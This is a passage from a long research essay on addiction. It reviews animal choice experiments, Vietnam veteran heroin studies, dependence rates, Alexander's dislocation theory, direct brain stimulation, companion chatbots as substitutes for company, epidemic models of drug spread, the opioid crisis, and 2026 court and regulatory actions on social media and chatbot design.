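In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever gave an injection of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats tried each lever beforehand, so they knew what it did. Overall, 94 percent preferred the sweet water. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, didn't change the preference, and making the rats wait up to 18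 seconds for the saccharin weakened it only slightly.

Eleven rats spent three weeks with cocaine available for six hours a day. Their daily intake more than tripled, which researchers regard as a hallmark of addiction. After ten days with saccharin available, none of them preferred cocaine to saccharin.

The rats' preference for saccharin over cocaine is evidence against the view that cocaine overrides every other goal, but it doesn't support a social account, because saccharin is not a social reward. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that sweetness is an unnaturally strong stimulus, because taste receptors evolved where sugar was scarce. If so, the rats gave up one artificial pleasure for a stronger one. The preference for sweetness is also less reliable with other drugs. Lenoir and others later found that rats chose heroin over a sweet alternative more often after long access to heroin.

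An alternative reward seems to reduce drug-seeking only if it is available at the moment of choice. *Exposure to sucrose during periods of withdrawal does not reduce cocaine-seeking behavior* describes rats that could drink sugar water during a 30-day break from cocaine. Afterwards, they sought the drug as much as rats that had drunk only plain water.

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by the US drug abuse institute where Venniro worked, reports that the rats opened the door more than 90 percent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. When experimenters took the drug away, rats pressed harder for it after 15 and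 45 days than on the first day, but rats that had given it up for company showed no such increase. This protection weakened when the door opened after a delay or when a shock came with it.

Rats don't choose company over every drug, however. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) reports that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. In another group, long isolation made rats work harder for company, but they still chose alcohol about 96 percent of the time, and kept choosing it when it required more than ten times as many lever presses as company did. A second laboratory found the same preference in a different strain of rat. Yet in earlier tests of more than 600 rats by Augier's team, only about 15 percent chose alcohol over saccharin.

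Surroundings can change which drug an animal prefers. *Heroin versus cocaine* (2018) compared rats that lived in the test chambers with rats that only visited them. The chambers were identical, but the residents tended to prefer heroin and the visitors cocaine.

The animal evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual social account. A good, immediately available alternative protects most animals from most drugs. Company is one such alternative, though rats seem to prefer sweet water.

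### Soldiers who came home

The best-known human evidence comes from the sociologist Lee Robins, who studied US soldiers returning from Vietnam in 1971, after reports of widespread heroin use had alarmed the government. *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said* recounts that Robins and colleagues reported that 85 percent of the men had been offered heroin there. Bergen-Cico writes in *The “Lee Robins Study” and Its Legacy, Part Two* that the heroin was also very pure.

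*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Wayne Hall and Megan Weier, 2016) reports that 34 percent of the men used heroin in Vietnam and 20 percent had symptoms of dependence. In their first year at home, 10 percent tried it again but only 1 percent became re-addicted. These are percentages of all the men, so roughly one in twenty of those who had been dependent became addicted again that year.

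Robins found that about half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin after their return, but only about an eighth became re-addicted. Heroin was harder to get at home, but that can't fully explain the low rate of re-addiction, because many of the men who got it stopped using it.

But coming home changed nearly everything at once. The men left behind danger, boredom, and cheap, pure heroin that they could smoke. At home they had families, jobs and neighbours who disapproved. Before they flew home, the army had tested their urine and made users detoxify. Most were young and had used heroin for months rather than decades. Robins also relied mainly on what the men told her interviewers, with urine tests as a partial check. Hall and Weier warn that people with a policy to promote often quote the findings selectively.

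*Vietnam veterans studies*, from ISSUP, a society of addiction professionals, notes that the few veterans who remained dependent after returning home had mostly used illicit drugs before joining the army. Heroin use in Vietnam was more common among men who came from large cities, had less schooling, or had a family history of drug use and crime.

People can also stop using heroin without having left a war. *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction* describes a 1967 study by Robins in which 22 people in the United States reported having been addicted to heroin. About four in five had not used it in the previous year, and those who had received treatment did no better than those who hadn't. *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans*, by contrast, covers veterans who were still in treatment for addiction. Those who had served in Vietnam did about as well over five years as those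 who hadn't, and the men who blamed their service mostly mentioned boredom and a lack of meaningful activity.

Stronger evidence that bad conditions cause drug use comes from more recent wars. Cesur, Sabia and Bradford compared US personnel whose overseas assignments exposed them to different amounts of combat, and found that combat increased painkiller abuse and heroin use. The military assigned people largely according to its needs, not according to who was already inclined to take drugs, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than Robins's was.

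### How many users become dependent

Most people who try a drug don't become dependent on it. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) cites clinical estimates that about one user in five moves from controlled to compulsive use. The figure varies by drug. In 1994 James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler published estimates for each drug, based on everyone in a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 who had ever used it.

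| Drug | Share of users who had ever been dependent |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
| Other stimulants | 11% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

Tobacco comes first on the list, though few people would call a cigarette the most intense pleasure there. Nicotine reaches the brain within seconds, and smokers can repeat the dose hundreds of times a week and still be able to work. This fits the distinction between wanting and liking. It also means the strength of a stimulus in the technical account can't be measured by how good it feels, and that speed and repetition may matter more.

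The share of users who become dependent on a drug can vary. In Vietnam, about 59 percent of heroin users had symptoms of dependence, more than twice the share in the American survey. The two studies defined dependence differently, so the comparison is rough. Defenders of the technical account can attribute the higher share to the heroin's purity and price, while defenders of the social account can attribute it to the war.

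### Does loneliness come first?

If the social account is right, loneliness or distress should come before compulsive use of games, social media and chatbots. Researchers can test this by surveying the same people repeatedly.

Problem gaming seems to be both a cause and an effect of loneliness and unmet psychological needs. Jeroen Lemmens, Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter (2011), in *Psychosocial causes and consequences of pathological game play*, surveyed Dutch teenagers twice, six months apart. Lonelier teenagers with lower self-esteem and weaker social skills were more likely to develop problems with gaming, and problem gaming predicted more loneliness. Netta Weinstein, Andrew Przybylski and Kou Murayama (2017) found a similar pattern in American adults. People whose needs for competence, independence and connection went unmet developed more symptoms of gaming disorder, and people with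 more symptoms tended to have those needs met less later.

The results for social media fit the social account less well. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms didn't predict more use. The study measured time spent rather than compulsive use, and something else in a child's life could have caused both changes.

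With AI, the order may be reversed. For *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The year-long survey of Character.AI users described in the previous section couldn't establish which came first.

Loneliness and distress are probably among the causes of compulsive use, but they don't explain most of it. Where compulsive use also makes people lonelier or more distressed, a small initial difference could grow. A lonely teenager games more, sees friends less, and has more reason to play the next month.

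### Dislocation

Alexander gave up animal experiments and developed a theory of addiction in people. By the 1980s, Gage and Sumnall explain, he saw it as a response to chronic distress. In *The Globalization of Addiction* (2008) he extended this to whole societies:

1. People need a stable place among others, which gives them both belonging and an identity of their own.
2. Free-market societies keep breaking such ties, by moving people around, making them compete and dissolving traditions. Alexander calls the result dislocation.
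3. Dislocated people cling to substitutes, which may be drugs but also gambling, work, money or a screen. The substitute harms them, yet it gives their days a structure that they would otherwise lack.
4. Treating individuals can therefore achieve little while society goes on producing dislocated people.

One of Alexander's main examples is the Indigenous peoples of western Canada, among whom he thinks addiction became common only after colonisation had destroyed their communities. Turchin and Denkenberger, by contrast, attribute the devastation that alcohol caused among native Siberians and Americans to a lack of enzymes adapted to alcohol. That explanation is doubtful, because the best-known enzyme variant, common in East Asia, protects people from alcoholism by making them flush and feel sick when they drink. The social explanation seems better here, though alcohol and dislocation often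 arrived together.

The protective variant also illustrates the main objection to Alexander, that biology affects who becomes addicted. David Goldman, Gabor Oroszi and Francesca Ducci (2005) used twin studies to put the heritability of addictions between about 40 and 70 percent, depending on the drug. Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't explain why one population has more addiction than another. If dislocation doubled everyone's risk, the rate would double and heritability might not change. The twin studies are therefore evidence against the claim that circumstances decide who becomes addicted, but they are compatible with the claim that circumstances raise the total.

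Adoption studies help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues (2012) studied more than 18,000 Swedish adoptees. Drug abuse affected 8.6 percent of those with a biological parent who had abused drugs, and 4.2 percent of the others. Adoptees were also about twice as likely to abuse drugs if an adoptive sibling did, even though the two were not biologically related. In this study, genes and upbringing had about equally strong effects.

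Well-connected people also become addicted. In a 1992 survey by Patrick Hughes and colleagues, about 8 percent of US doctors reported having abused or been dependent on alcohol or drugs at some time. Doctors used illegal drugs less than other people but were more likely to take opioids and sedatives, which they could prescribe for themselves. Alexander can answer that a person with a good job may still be inwardly dislocated. But if addiction counts as evidence of dislocation, no case could contradict the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure dislocation before the addiction begins.

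Close ties can also spread a habit. *The positive reinforcing effects of cocaine and opposite-sex social contact* notes that drug use by friends and family is among the most reliable predictors of a person's own use. Laboratory animals also take more of a drug when a partner is taking it, and less when the partner abstains. In 1965 about 42 percent of American adults smoked, and many had learned to smoke in company. Spending time with people who don't share the habit seems to protect against it.

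### If the stimulus were stronger

Defenders of the technical account can reply that all this evidence concerns weak stimuli. Drugs reach the reward system through the blood, act on much else, and lose some of their effect as the body adapts. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that stimulating neurons directly would avoid this tolerance.

In Geneva, Vincent Pascoli and colleagues gave mice a lever that switched on a laser in the brain, making their dopamine neurons fire. Medical Xpress reports that when pressing also brought a weak electric shock, 60 percent of the mice kept pressing and 40 percent soon stopped. In similar tests with cocaine, only about a fifth of rats persist through shocks after months of use. The species and procedures differ, but a much larger share of animals persisted for the more direct stimulus. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi,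 Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) also reports that mice pressing for such stimulation didn't slow down the way mice pressing for food do once they are full.

Evidence is mixed on whether animals choose a drug more often when the dose is higher. Lenoir's rats chose saccharin over cocaine even at higher doses of cocaine. But *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* shows that four monkeys choosing between cocaine and food pellets took cocaine more often at each higher dose. A higher dose may draw animals away from a weak alternative but not from a strong one.

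The Geneva mice are also a puzzle for both accounts. They were genetically identical and received the same stimulus, and the compulsive ones had not been treated worse. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) traced the difference to a connection between a region involved in decisions and the dorsal striatum, which was stronger in mice that persisted. Strengthening it in mice that had stopped made them compulsive, and weakening it in mice that had persisted had the opposite effect. It is unknown why the connection differed between mice, but small differences in experience or chance may be responsible.

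Some individuals may be vulnerable because the harm deters them less, even if they want the stimulation no more than others do. Yang, Chen and colleagues repeated the test in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) and found that the compulsive mice and the others had worked equally hard for the laser before the shocks began. In the mice that kept working for the laser despite the shocks, neurons in a midbrain area involved in defence responded less to the shock.

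A stronger stimulus would probably capture more people than drugs do, but these experiments don't show that it would capture nearly everyone. Two fifths of the mice gave up the laser stimulation to avoid a weak shock, even though they had no companion or sweet water as an alternative. A better test would offer those alternatives alongside the laser and gradually raise its intensity. If almost every mouse still chose the laser, whatever else was available, that would be strong evidence against the social account.

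### If a machine supplied the company

The other technical reply is that company does protect people, but engineers may learn to imitate it. The reward of company can already be produced without company, at least in rats. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified neurons that became active when rats spent time with younger rats. Rats would then work to have those neurons stimulated, with no other rat involved.

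An imitation of company could preserve or remove the protection against drugs, depending on how company protects people. If it protects them by being enjoyable, a good imitation might work as well as friends do. It might even work better, since Venniro's rats chose company more often when it came promptly and without pain. Friends are often busy and sometimes hurtful, while a chatbot answers at once and rarely rejects anyone. The danger would then be that people replaced their friends with the imitation.

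If company protects mainly through obligations, as Alexander's team suspected it did for their rats, today's companion apps would fail in a different way, because users have no obligations to them. A friend may be relying on someone to collect a child from school, and would notice if that person were drunk at noon. Designers could make an app detect heavy drinking and discourage it, but users could switch to one that didn't.

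The chatbot trials in the previous section give some early evidence. Lonely students benefited from texting a stranger but not from texting a chatbot designed as a supportive friend, so the chatbot was too weak an imitation to replace people. Kirk's warm chatbots left users wanting more AI companionship without improving their social health. A chatbot can take up time people would have spent with others even if it doesn't satisfy their need for company.

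None of these trials measured drug use, and none lasted long enough to show whether friendships weakened. A more informative trial would randomly assign lonely people to a companion app or no app and follow them for a year or two, recording how much they drink, gamble and see their friends. If the people with the app saw their friends less and drank no less, that would strongly support the technical reply. If they gained confidence and saw more of other people, companion apps would be one of the protections that the social account recommends.

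## How a pleasure technology spreads and what holds it back

A stimulus that captures one user in five does little harm to the world if hardly anyone tries it. To become a global problem, it has to gain new users faster than existing ones stop. Turchin and Denkenberger, who study global catastrophes, give the most direct account of how that could happen. They ask what properties a pleasure would need to escape the controls that have contained every earlier one.

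### What a super-drug would need

In Turchin and Denkenberger's view, addictions have stopped short of a global catastrophe because each one either developed slowly enough for societies to respond or affected only a small part of the population. A catastrophic "super-drug" would have to work worldwide, over whole lifetimes, on a large share of humanity. They list the properties that would help it do so:

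- **It spreads as knowledge.** Their example is the choking game, in which teenagers cut off their own air for a brief high. Nobody has to smuggle anything. A new setting for a brain implant that people already own would spread in the same way.
- **It is easy to use.** People take more of whatever is within reach.
- **It escalates.** Each increase in the dose feels better than the last, as with the antidepressant tianeptine, which becomes euphoric in large amounts.
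- **Users recruit others.** Someone might give friends a first dose in order to sell them the second.
- **The harm is delayed and hidden.** A prescribed painkiller doesn't look like the start of an addiction, and some stimulants make people more sociable at first.
- **It overwhelms controls.** Americans went on drinking during Prohibition.
- **An ideology supports it**, such as short-term hedonism or nihilism.

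Some of these properties conflict. If everyone can make the super-drug at home from free instructions, nobody profits from recruiting customers, so it would have to spread through enthusiasm alone. The harm also has to arrive within a fairly narrow period. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a quick death would warn other people off, while a very slow one would give society time to adapt. They don't say how many of the properties a super-drug needs, or how likely any combination is.

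Existing pleasures suggest that free knowledge matters less than the list implies. The choking game costs nothing and police cannot seize it, yet Turchin and Denkenberger cite only 82 deaths from it in the United States from 1995 to 2007, or about six a year. Cigarettes fit the rest of the list much better. They were cheap and easy to use, smokers offered them to friends, and the harm took decades to appear. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. But smokers still went to work and raised children, so there was no mass withdrawal from society.

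Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a danger that doesn't depend on large numbers of users. People who want drugs might buy or build equipment for making them from engineered yeast or bacteria, and the same equipment could make toxins or viruses. They also imagine a "happiness pandemic" of drug-producing gut bacteria, which carriers would willingly pass on. In 2015 Christina Smolke's laboratory at Stanford engineered yeast that made the opioid hydrocodone, but a single dose would have taken thousands of gallons of the yeast. By 2024 a company she co-founded was making an opioid ingredient by fermentation on an industrial scale, which is still far from making it at home. If this danger materialises, it will mainly be a biological weapons problem, and pleasure will be one reason people own the equipment.

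### What protects people, and some loose figures

Several things can limit the spread of a super-drug. Most people who could get hard drugs never try them. Turchin and Denkenberger add that some brains are less prone to addiction than others, and that people can override a craving by following a rule, which animals do less well. They also expect a variety of artificial pleasures to protect people, because someone who moves between many of them lives a fairly ordinary life. Societies also adapt, either by banning a new pleasure or by making a milder form of it customary, as the French did with wine.

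Turchin and Denkenberger worry most that technology will advance faster than people can adapt to it. In 2018 they thought an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies could come within 10 to 30 years. They call this a "reward-stimulating technology overhang" but leave the term's definition blank. Besides the usual penalties and stigma, they propose upgrading the human brain so that it can't wirehead without limit. They also report a more practical suggestion from the writer J. Taylor, who would legally cap the strength of stimulation and have devices switch off from time to time. Taylor warns that very strict rules would fuel a black market in unsafe operations.

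In 2017, 70,237 Americans died of drug overdoses, and 47,600 of those deaths involved an opioid, according to the final count from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Turchin and Denkenberger incorrectly write that opiates killed 49,000 Americans that year and all other drugs killed 72,000. Their second number was a provisional total that already included opioids, so adding the two gives a total more than 70 percent too high. They also divide drug deaths from 2017 by all American deaths in 2015, but this makes little difference. They get a share of 2.6 percent, and using 2017 figures for both gives about 2.5 percent.

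They write that drinking more than 100 grams of alcohol a week takes five years off life expectancy, but the study they cite, by Angela Wood and colleagues (2018), found a loss that large only above 350 grams. Between 100 and 200 grams, the loss was about six months. Their figure of ten years for smoking is roughly what an average smoker loses, and the loss across a whole population is much smaller. These errors make pleasures look deadlier than they are, but the list of properties doesn't depend on these figures.

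Despite these worries, Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that reward stimulation alone is "very unlikely" to cause human extinction directly, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time. They think it could contribute to the collapse of a society with other problems. The conclusion seems right for human wireheading, even if a super-drug meets every item on their list, since some people would still refuse it.

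### Counting recruits

A simple piece of mathematics shows how the properties on the list combine. White and Comiskey (2007), in *Heroin epidemics, treatment and ODE modelling*, adapted the equations that epidemiologists use for infections. They divide a population into people who might start using heroin, untreated users, and users in treatment. Untreated users "infect" others by introducing them to the drug. The result that matters most is the number of people whom one user recruits, on average, before stopping:

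R₀ = β₁ / (p + μ + δ₁)

Here β₁ is the number of people an untreated user recruits per year while nearly everyone else is a non-user. The denominator is the total yearly rate at which untreated use ends, where *p* is the rate of entering treatment, μ is the rate of dying from unrelated causes, and δ₁ is the rate of quitting unaided or dying from the drug. Use grows if R₀ is above 1, because each user more than replaces themselves, and a new habit normally dies out if R₀ is below 1.

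Suppose each user recruits an average of 0.30 people a year. Every year, 10 percent of users enter treatment, 6 percent quit unaided, 2 percent die from the drug and 2 percent die of something else. Untreated use therefore ends at a rate of 0.20 a year and lasts five years on average, so R₀ is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The number of users grows by about 10 percent a year at first and doubles in roughly seven years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

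| Change | Recruits per user per year | Rate of stopping per year | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| The product is twice as easy to pass on | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Unaided quitting falls from 6 to 1 percent | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| The product no longer kills anyone | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| Twice as many users enter treatment | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Recruitment halves | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

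Engineers can produce the cases in the second, third and fourth rows by making a pleasure easier to share, harder to give up or safer. A safer product spreads further because its users live longer and recruit more people. *A Scoping Review of Drug Epidemic Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result from models by Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues, where making drug use less harmful can increase total harm, depending on how common drug use already is.

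The last two rows are changes a society can make. Halving recruitment does more than doubling treatment, and White and Comiskey conclude from a general version of this comparison that prevention is better than cure. But they compare equal percentage changes and don't account for cost. Halving recruitment might be much harder than doubling treatment, especially in a country like the United States, where only a minority of people with opioid addiction receive any treatment, according to *Modeling the Dynamics of Heroin and Illicit Opioid Use Disorder*.

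R₀ also doesn't measure how fast use spreads. If people passed on an app ten times as fast as the drug in the first row and gave it up ten times as fast, its R₀ would still be 1.5, but the number of users would double in about eight months. Legislation that would come in time for the drug could therefore come far too late for the app.

Relapse can make a widespread habit difficult to reverse. In White and Comiskey's model, users in treatment relapse when they meet untreated users, so a large enough population of users could sustain itself even with R₀ below 1. Relapse would have to be very strong for this to happen. In the example above, if treated users recovered or died from the drug at a rate of 8 percent a year, the relapse coefficient would have to exceed 2. *A comparison of heroin epidemic models (2015)* puts the coefficient at about 0.8, using data from Dublin.

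The same source puts recruitment in Dublin at about 0.02 and predicts little variation elsewhere. That rate can't be right for every period. At that rate, heroin use would have died out if more than 2 percent of users stopped in each unit of time, yet White and Comiskey report that the number of people seeking treatment in Ireland rose from 5 in 1979 to 239 in 1983. Recruitment evidently varies a lot, but the model takes it as given. The model also assumes that everyone is equally susceptible and equally likely to meet a user. Of the 48 drug models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used data or conditions from a real place.

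For a commercial pleasure, the epidemic model's largest omission is recruitment by sources other than users. A sales representative, a doctor or an app preinstalled on a new phone can each bring in customers who have never met a user, so use can spread widely even if users recruit no one (R₀ = 0).

### Despair or supply

The American opioid epidemic can help test what leads people to take up a pleasure technology. In *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton argue that overdoses should be grouped with suicide and alcoholic liver disease. All three rose among middle-aged white Americans, mostly those without a four-year degree, whose wages, marriages and communities had been deteriorating for decades. Case and Deaton also blame drug companies severely, but in their account the companies were selling to people who were already vulnerable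 to opioids.

Christopher Ruhm tested the economic part of this argument in *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic* (2019), using changes in American counties from 1999 to 2015. Overdose deaths rose more where the economy declined, but economic change explained less than a tenth of the increase, and even that share could easily be due to other differences between the counties. Ruhm concluded that the availability and cost of drugs mattered much more.

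Economic decline and despair are different things, and county statistics might miss a slow loss of status or companionship. Sudden local shocks also seem to have done harm. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) compared manufacturing counties that lost a car assembly plant with others that kept theirs. Five years after a closure, opioid deaths were about 85 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Ruhm's result shows that economic decline wasn't the main cause nationally, but it doesn't show that losing a livelihood is harmless.

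The best evidence on supply comes from state prescription rules. When Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, five states, including California, New York and Texas, required doctors to write prescriptions for such drugs on three-part forms and send a copy to the state. Purdue expected doctors there to avoid the drug and marketed it less. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Abby Alpert and colleagues (2022) found that OxyContin distribution in those states was less than half that in other states. The five states had higher overdose death rates before 1996, but deaths then grew much more slowly there, and the difference lasted for two decades, long after the states stopped using the forms. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had over a third fewer overdose deaths if they had started with the same rules.

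This counts against the part of the social account that stresses distress, but it supports the part that stresses business and institutions. The pill was the same in every state, but the prescription form and the number of sales visits differed, and those differences changed how many people died.

Later events fit the technical account better. In 2010, Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that users switched to heroin, and heroin deaths replaced those the new pill prevented. Dealers then moved to fentanyl, which is far stronger and easier to smuggle. By the CDC's counts, deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to about 74,000 in 2022. Part of that rise occurred because the drug was more lethal, not because more people used it, so deaths are a poor measure of how far a pleasure technology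 has spread.

Overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at about 108,000 in 2022 and fell to about 80,000 in 2024. The CDC's provisional count for the year to August 2025 was about 73,000. Despair is unlikely to have fallen that quickly. Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2026 that a shortage of fentanyl was an important cause of the decline. Wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, probably also contributed. Many of the most vulnerable users had died in earlier years, which may have reduced later deaths.

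### Opium in China

Historians have revised the picture of opium's effect on nineteenth-century China, the usual example of a society ruined by a pleasure. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a social crisis there to which opium contributed. R. K. Newman argued in *Opium Smoking in Late Imperial China* (1995) that most smokers were light or occasional users. In *Narcotic Culture* (2004), Frank Dikötter, Lars Laamann and Zhou Xun describe opium as a medicine for pain, fever and diarrhoea that hosts also offered guests, with rituals that limited how much people smoked. They think prohibition did more damage than the drug, because it pushed people towards morphine and heroin, often injected with dirty needles.

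The revision may go too far. Some of the testimony about harmless, moderate smoking came from officials and merchants who profited from the trade. Estimates from around the time of the 1909 International Opium Commission in Shanghai range from about 13 million to more than 20 million smokers, perhaps 3 to 5 percent of the population, so even a minority of heavy smokers was a very large number of people. War and famine also devastated China in the same century, which makes it hard to isolate opium's effects.

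China's experience with opium shows that widespread use can be reversed. By the early 1900s Chinese farmers were growing most of the country's opium, so the supply no longer depended on imports. The Communist government nevertheless almost eliminated opium smoking within a few years of 1949, using mass campaigns, forced treatment and executions. *Modeling the Dynamics of Drug Spreading in China* gives an official count of 2.14 million users of all illegal drugs at the end of 2019, or about 0.15 percent of the population. Few democracies could or should copy these methods. Their success also depended on being able to find poppy fields, and there is no equivalent to find when people can download a pleasure.

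### The business of compulsion

Sellers of opium and OxyContin profited from heavy use. The historian David Courtwright generalises from such cases in *The Age of Addiction* (2019). He calls industries that encourage excessive consumption "limbic capitalism", after the limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in emotion and motivation. Governments that collect taxes from these industries often help them. In his history, sellers keep making pleasures cheaper, stronger and easier to get, and those who hold back lose out to competitors.

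Companies that sell addictive products have a strong incentive to keep their heaviest users, who do much of the buying. The economist Philip Cook estimated that the heaviest-drinking tenth of American adults drink more than half of the country's alcohol. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers provided about 40 percent of the money spent on gambling machines. A company in either business would lose a large part of its income if its most compulsive customers quit, even if nobody there had meant to make them compulsive.

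In *Addiction by Design* (2012), based on years of research in Las Vegas, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes how manufacturers of gambling machines measured "time on device" and redesigned the machines to increase it. They replaced levers with buttons and coins with banknotes and cards, and a practised video poker player could finish a hand every three or four seconds. Regular players told Schüll that they played to stay in "the zone", a state in which they stopped noticing time, money and other people, rather than to win. Some found a big win an irritating interruption. This looks like wanting without much liking, and changes to an ordinary machine produced it without any direct contact with the brain.

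Schüll locates the addiction in the interaction between the player and the machine, so her work doesn't belong wholly to either account. Norway provides a test of whether removing the machine helps. The government banned banknote slots on gambling machines in 2006 and removed the machines in 2007. Ingeborg Rossow and Marianne Hansen (2016) report that total gambling and problem gambling fell, and that players didn't simply move to other games. Less aggressive machines, with compulsory player cards and loss limits, arrived later. The machine clearly mattered, as the technical account holds, but removing it required a government willing to give up the business.

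The profit motive also sets a limit that Turchin and Denkenberger overlook. A customer who stops working can't pay for long, and advertisers have little interest in someone who buys nothing. A company with a monopoly on engineered pleasure would therefore have a reason to keep its users employed. The limit is weaker when many companies compete for the same person's free time, because each gains from taking another hour while all of them share the loss if that person loses their job. It would disappear if governments paid people an income they could spend on pleasure without working.

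### What courts and regulators had done by late 2026

In 2026 the law began to treat compulsive use of social media as a fault in the product. This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026), summarising an NPR report, describes the first verdict of its kind. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman whose compulsive use as a child had contributed to depression and anxiety. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and constant notifications rather than particular posts. More than 2,000 similar suits were pending. The judge let the verdict stand in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and AP (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed.

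Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) criticises the verdict on two grounds. It argues that many experts reject the idea of social media addiction on which such cases depend, and that the lawyers relabelled editorial choices as design defects to get round Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The first objection is fair as far as evidence goes, since a jury decides about one person and can't establish how often an app causes harm. The second is less convincing for a feature like autoplay, which works the same way whatever the video contains.

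The largest change came from a legal settlement with Meta. Attorneys general from several states took the company to trial in August 2026, accusing it of designing features to addict children. Within ten days, it had settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), most of the terms last ten years. Teenagers are limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent lets them lift the limit, and they are blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. Private messages are exempt from the limits. Teenagers also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalise.

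Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the terms do not restrict infinite scroll. The payment is also small relative to Meta's revenue. Meta puts the guaranteed part at about $12.7 billion over ten years, or $1.27 billion a year, which is about 0.6 percent of the $201 billion in 2025 revenue that Ortutay (2026) gives in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

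Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Under the settlement, it will pay a further $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions, including a one-hour limit, and make matching payments. Bansal and Hendrix add that Meta's own limits would then tighten too. This condition suits Meta, which doesn't want to lose users to rivals, but it is also sensible, because each company gains when another limits its users' time.

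School districts have brought their own cases, more than 1,600 of them in 2026. One Kentucky district settled with Google in May, shortly before trial. Boninger (2026), in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, objects that the settlement entrenches Google's products in the district's schools and releases the company from responsibility for future harm. If other districts accept the same terms, the lawsuits could increase students' use of the defendants' products.

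The European Union has gone further in challenging engagement optimisation itself. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a preliminary finding in February that TikTok's infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode", in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. On 6 November EU regulators issued their third set of preliminary findings against TikTok that year, this time about the "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows users more of whatever subject interests them, even when that subject is sadness or body image.

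EU regulators want TikTok to stop basing video recommendations on viewing time and to give more weight to what users say they want (Chan 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). That would change the score the system learns to raise, whereas a time limit only restricts how long each person uses it. An official described the case as "addressing a business model" (Martin 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok calls the findings fundamentally inaccurate, and the Commission has yet to make a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of annual revenue.

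Laws on companion chatbots are weaker. New York's, in force since November 2025, makes operators remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. California's followed in January 2026 and makes operators have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and send reminders every three hours to users known to be minors. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards of the kind slot machines use, but legislators removed that clause. A reminder after three hours will reach very few people. In the month-long ChatGPT trial described earlier, the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

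### Do limits work?

Australia went further than any of these laws in December 2025, when it became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. By mid-January the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That number doesn't measure how much less teenagers used the platforms, because a teenager can open another account or watch without one.

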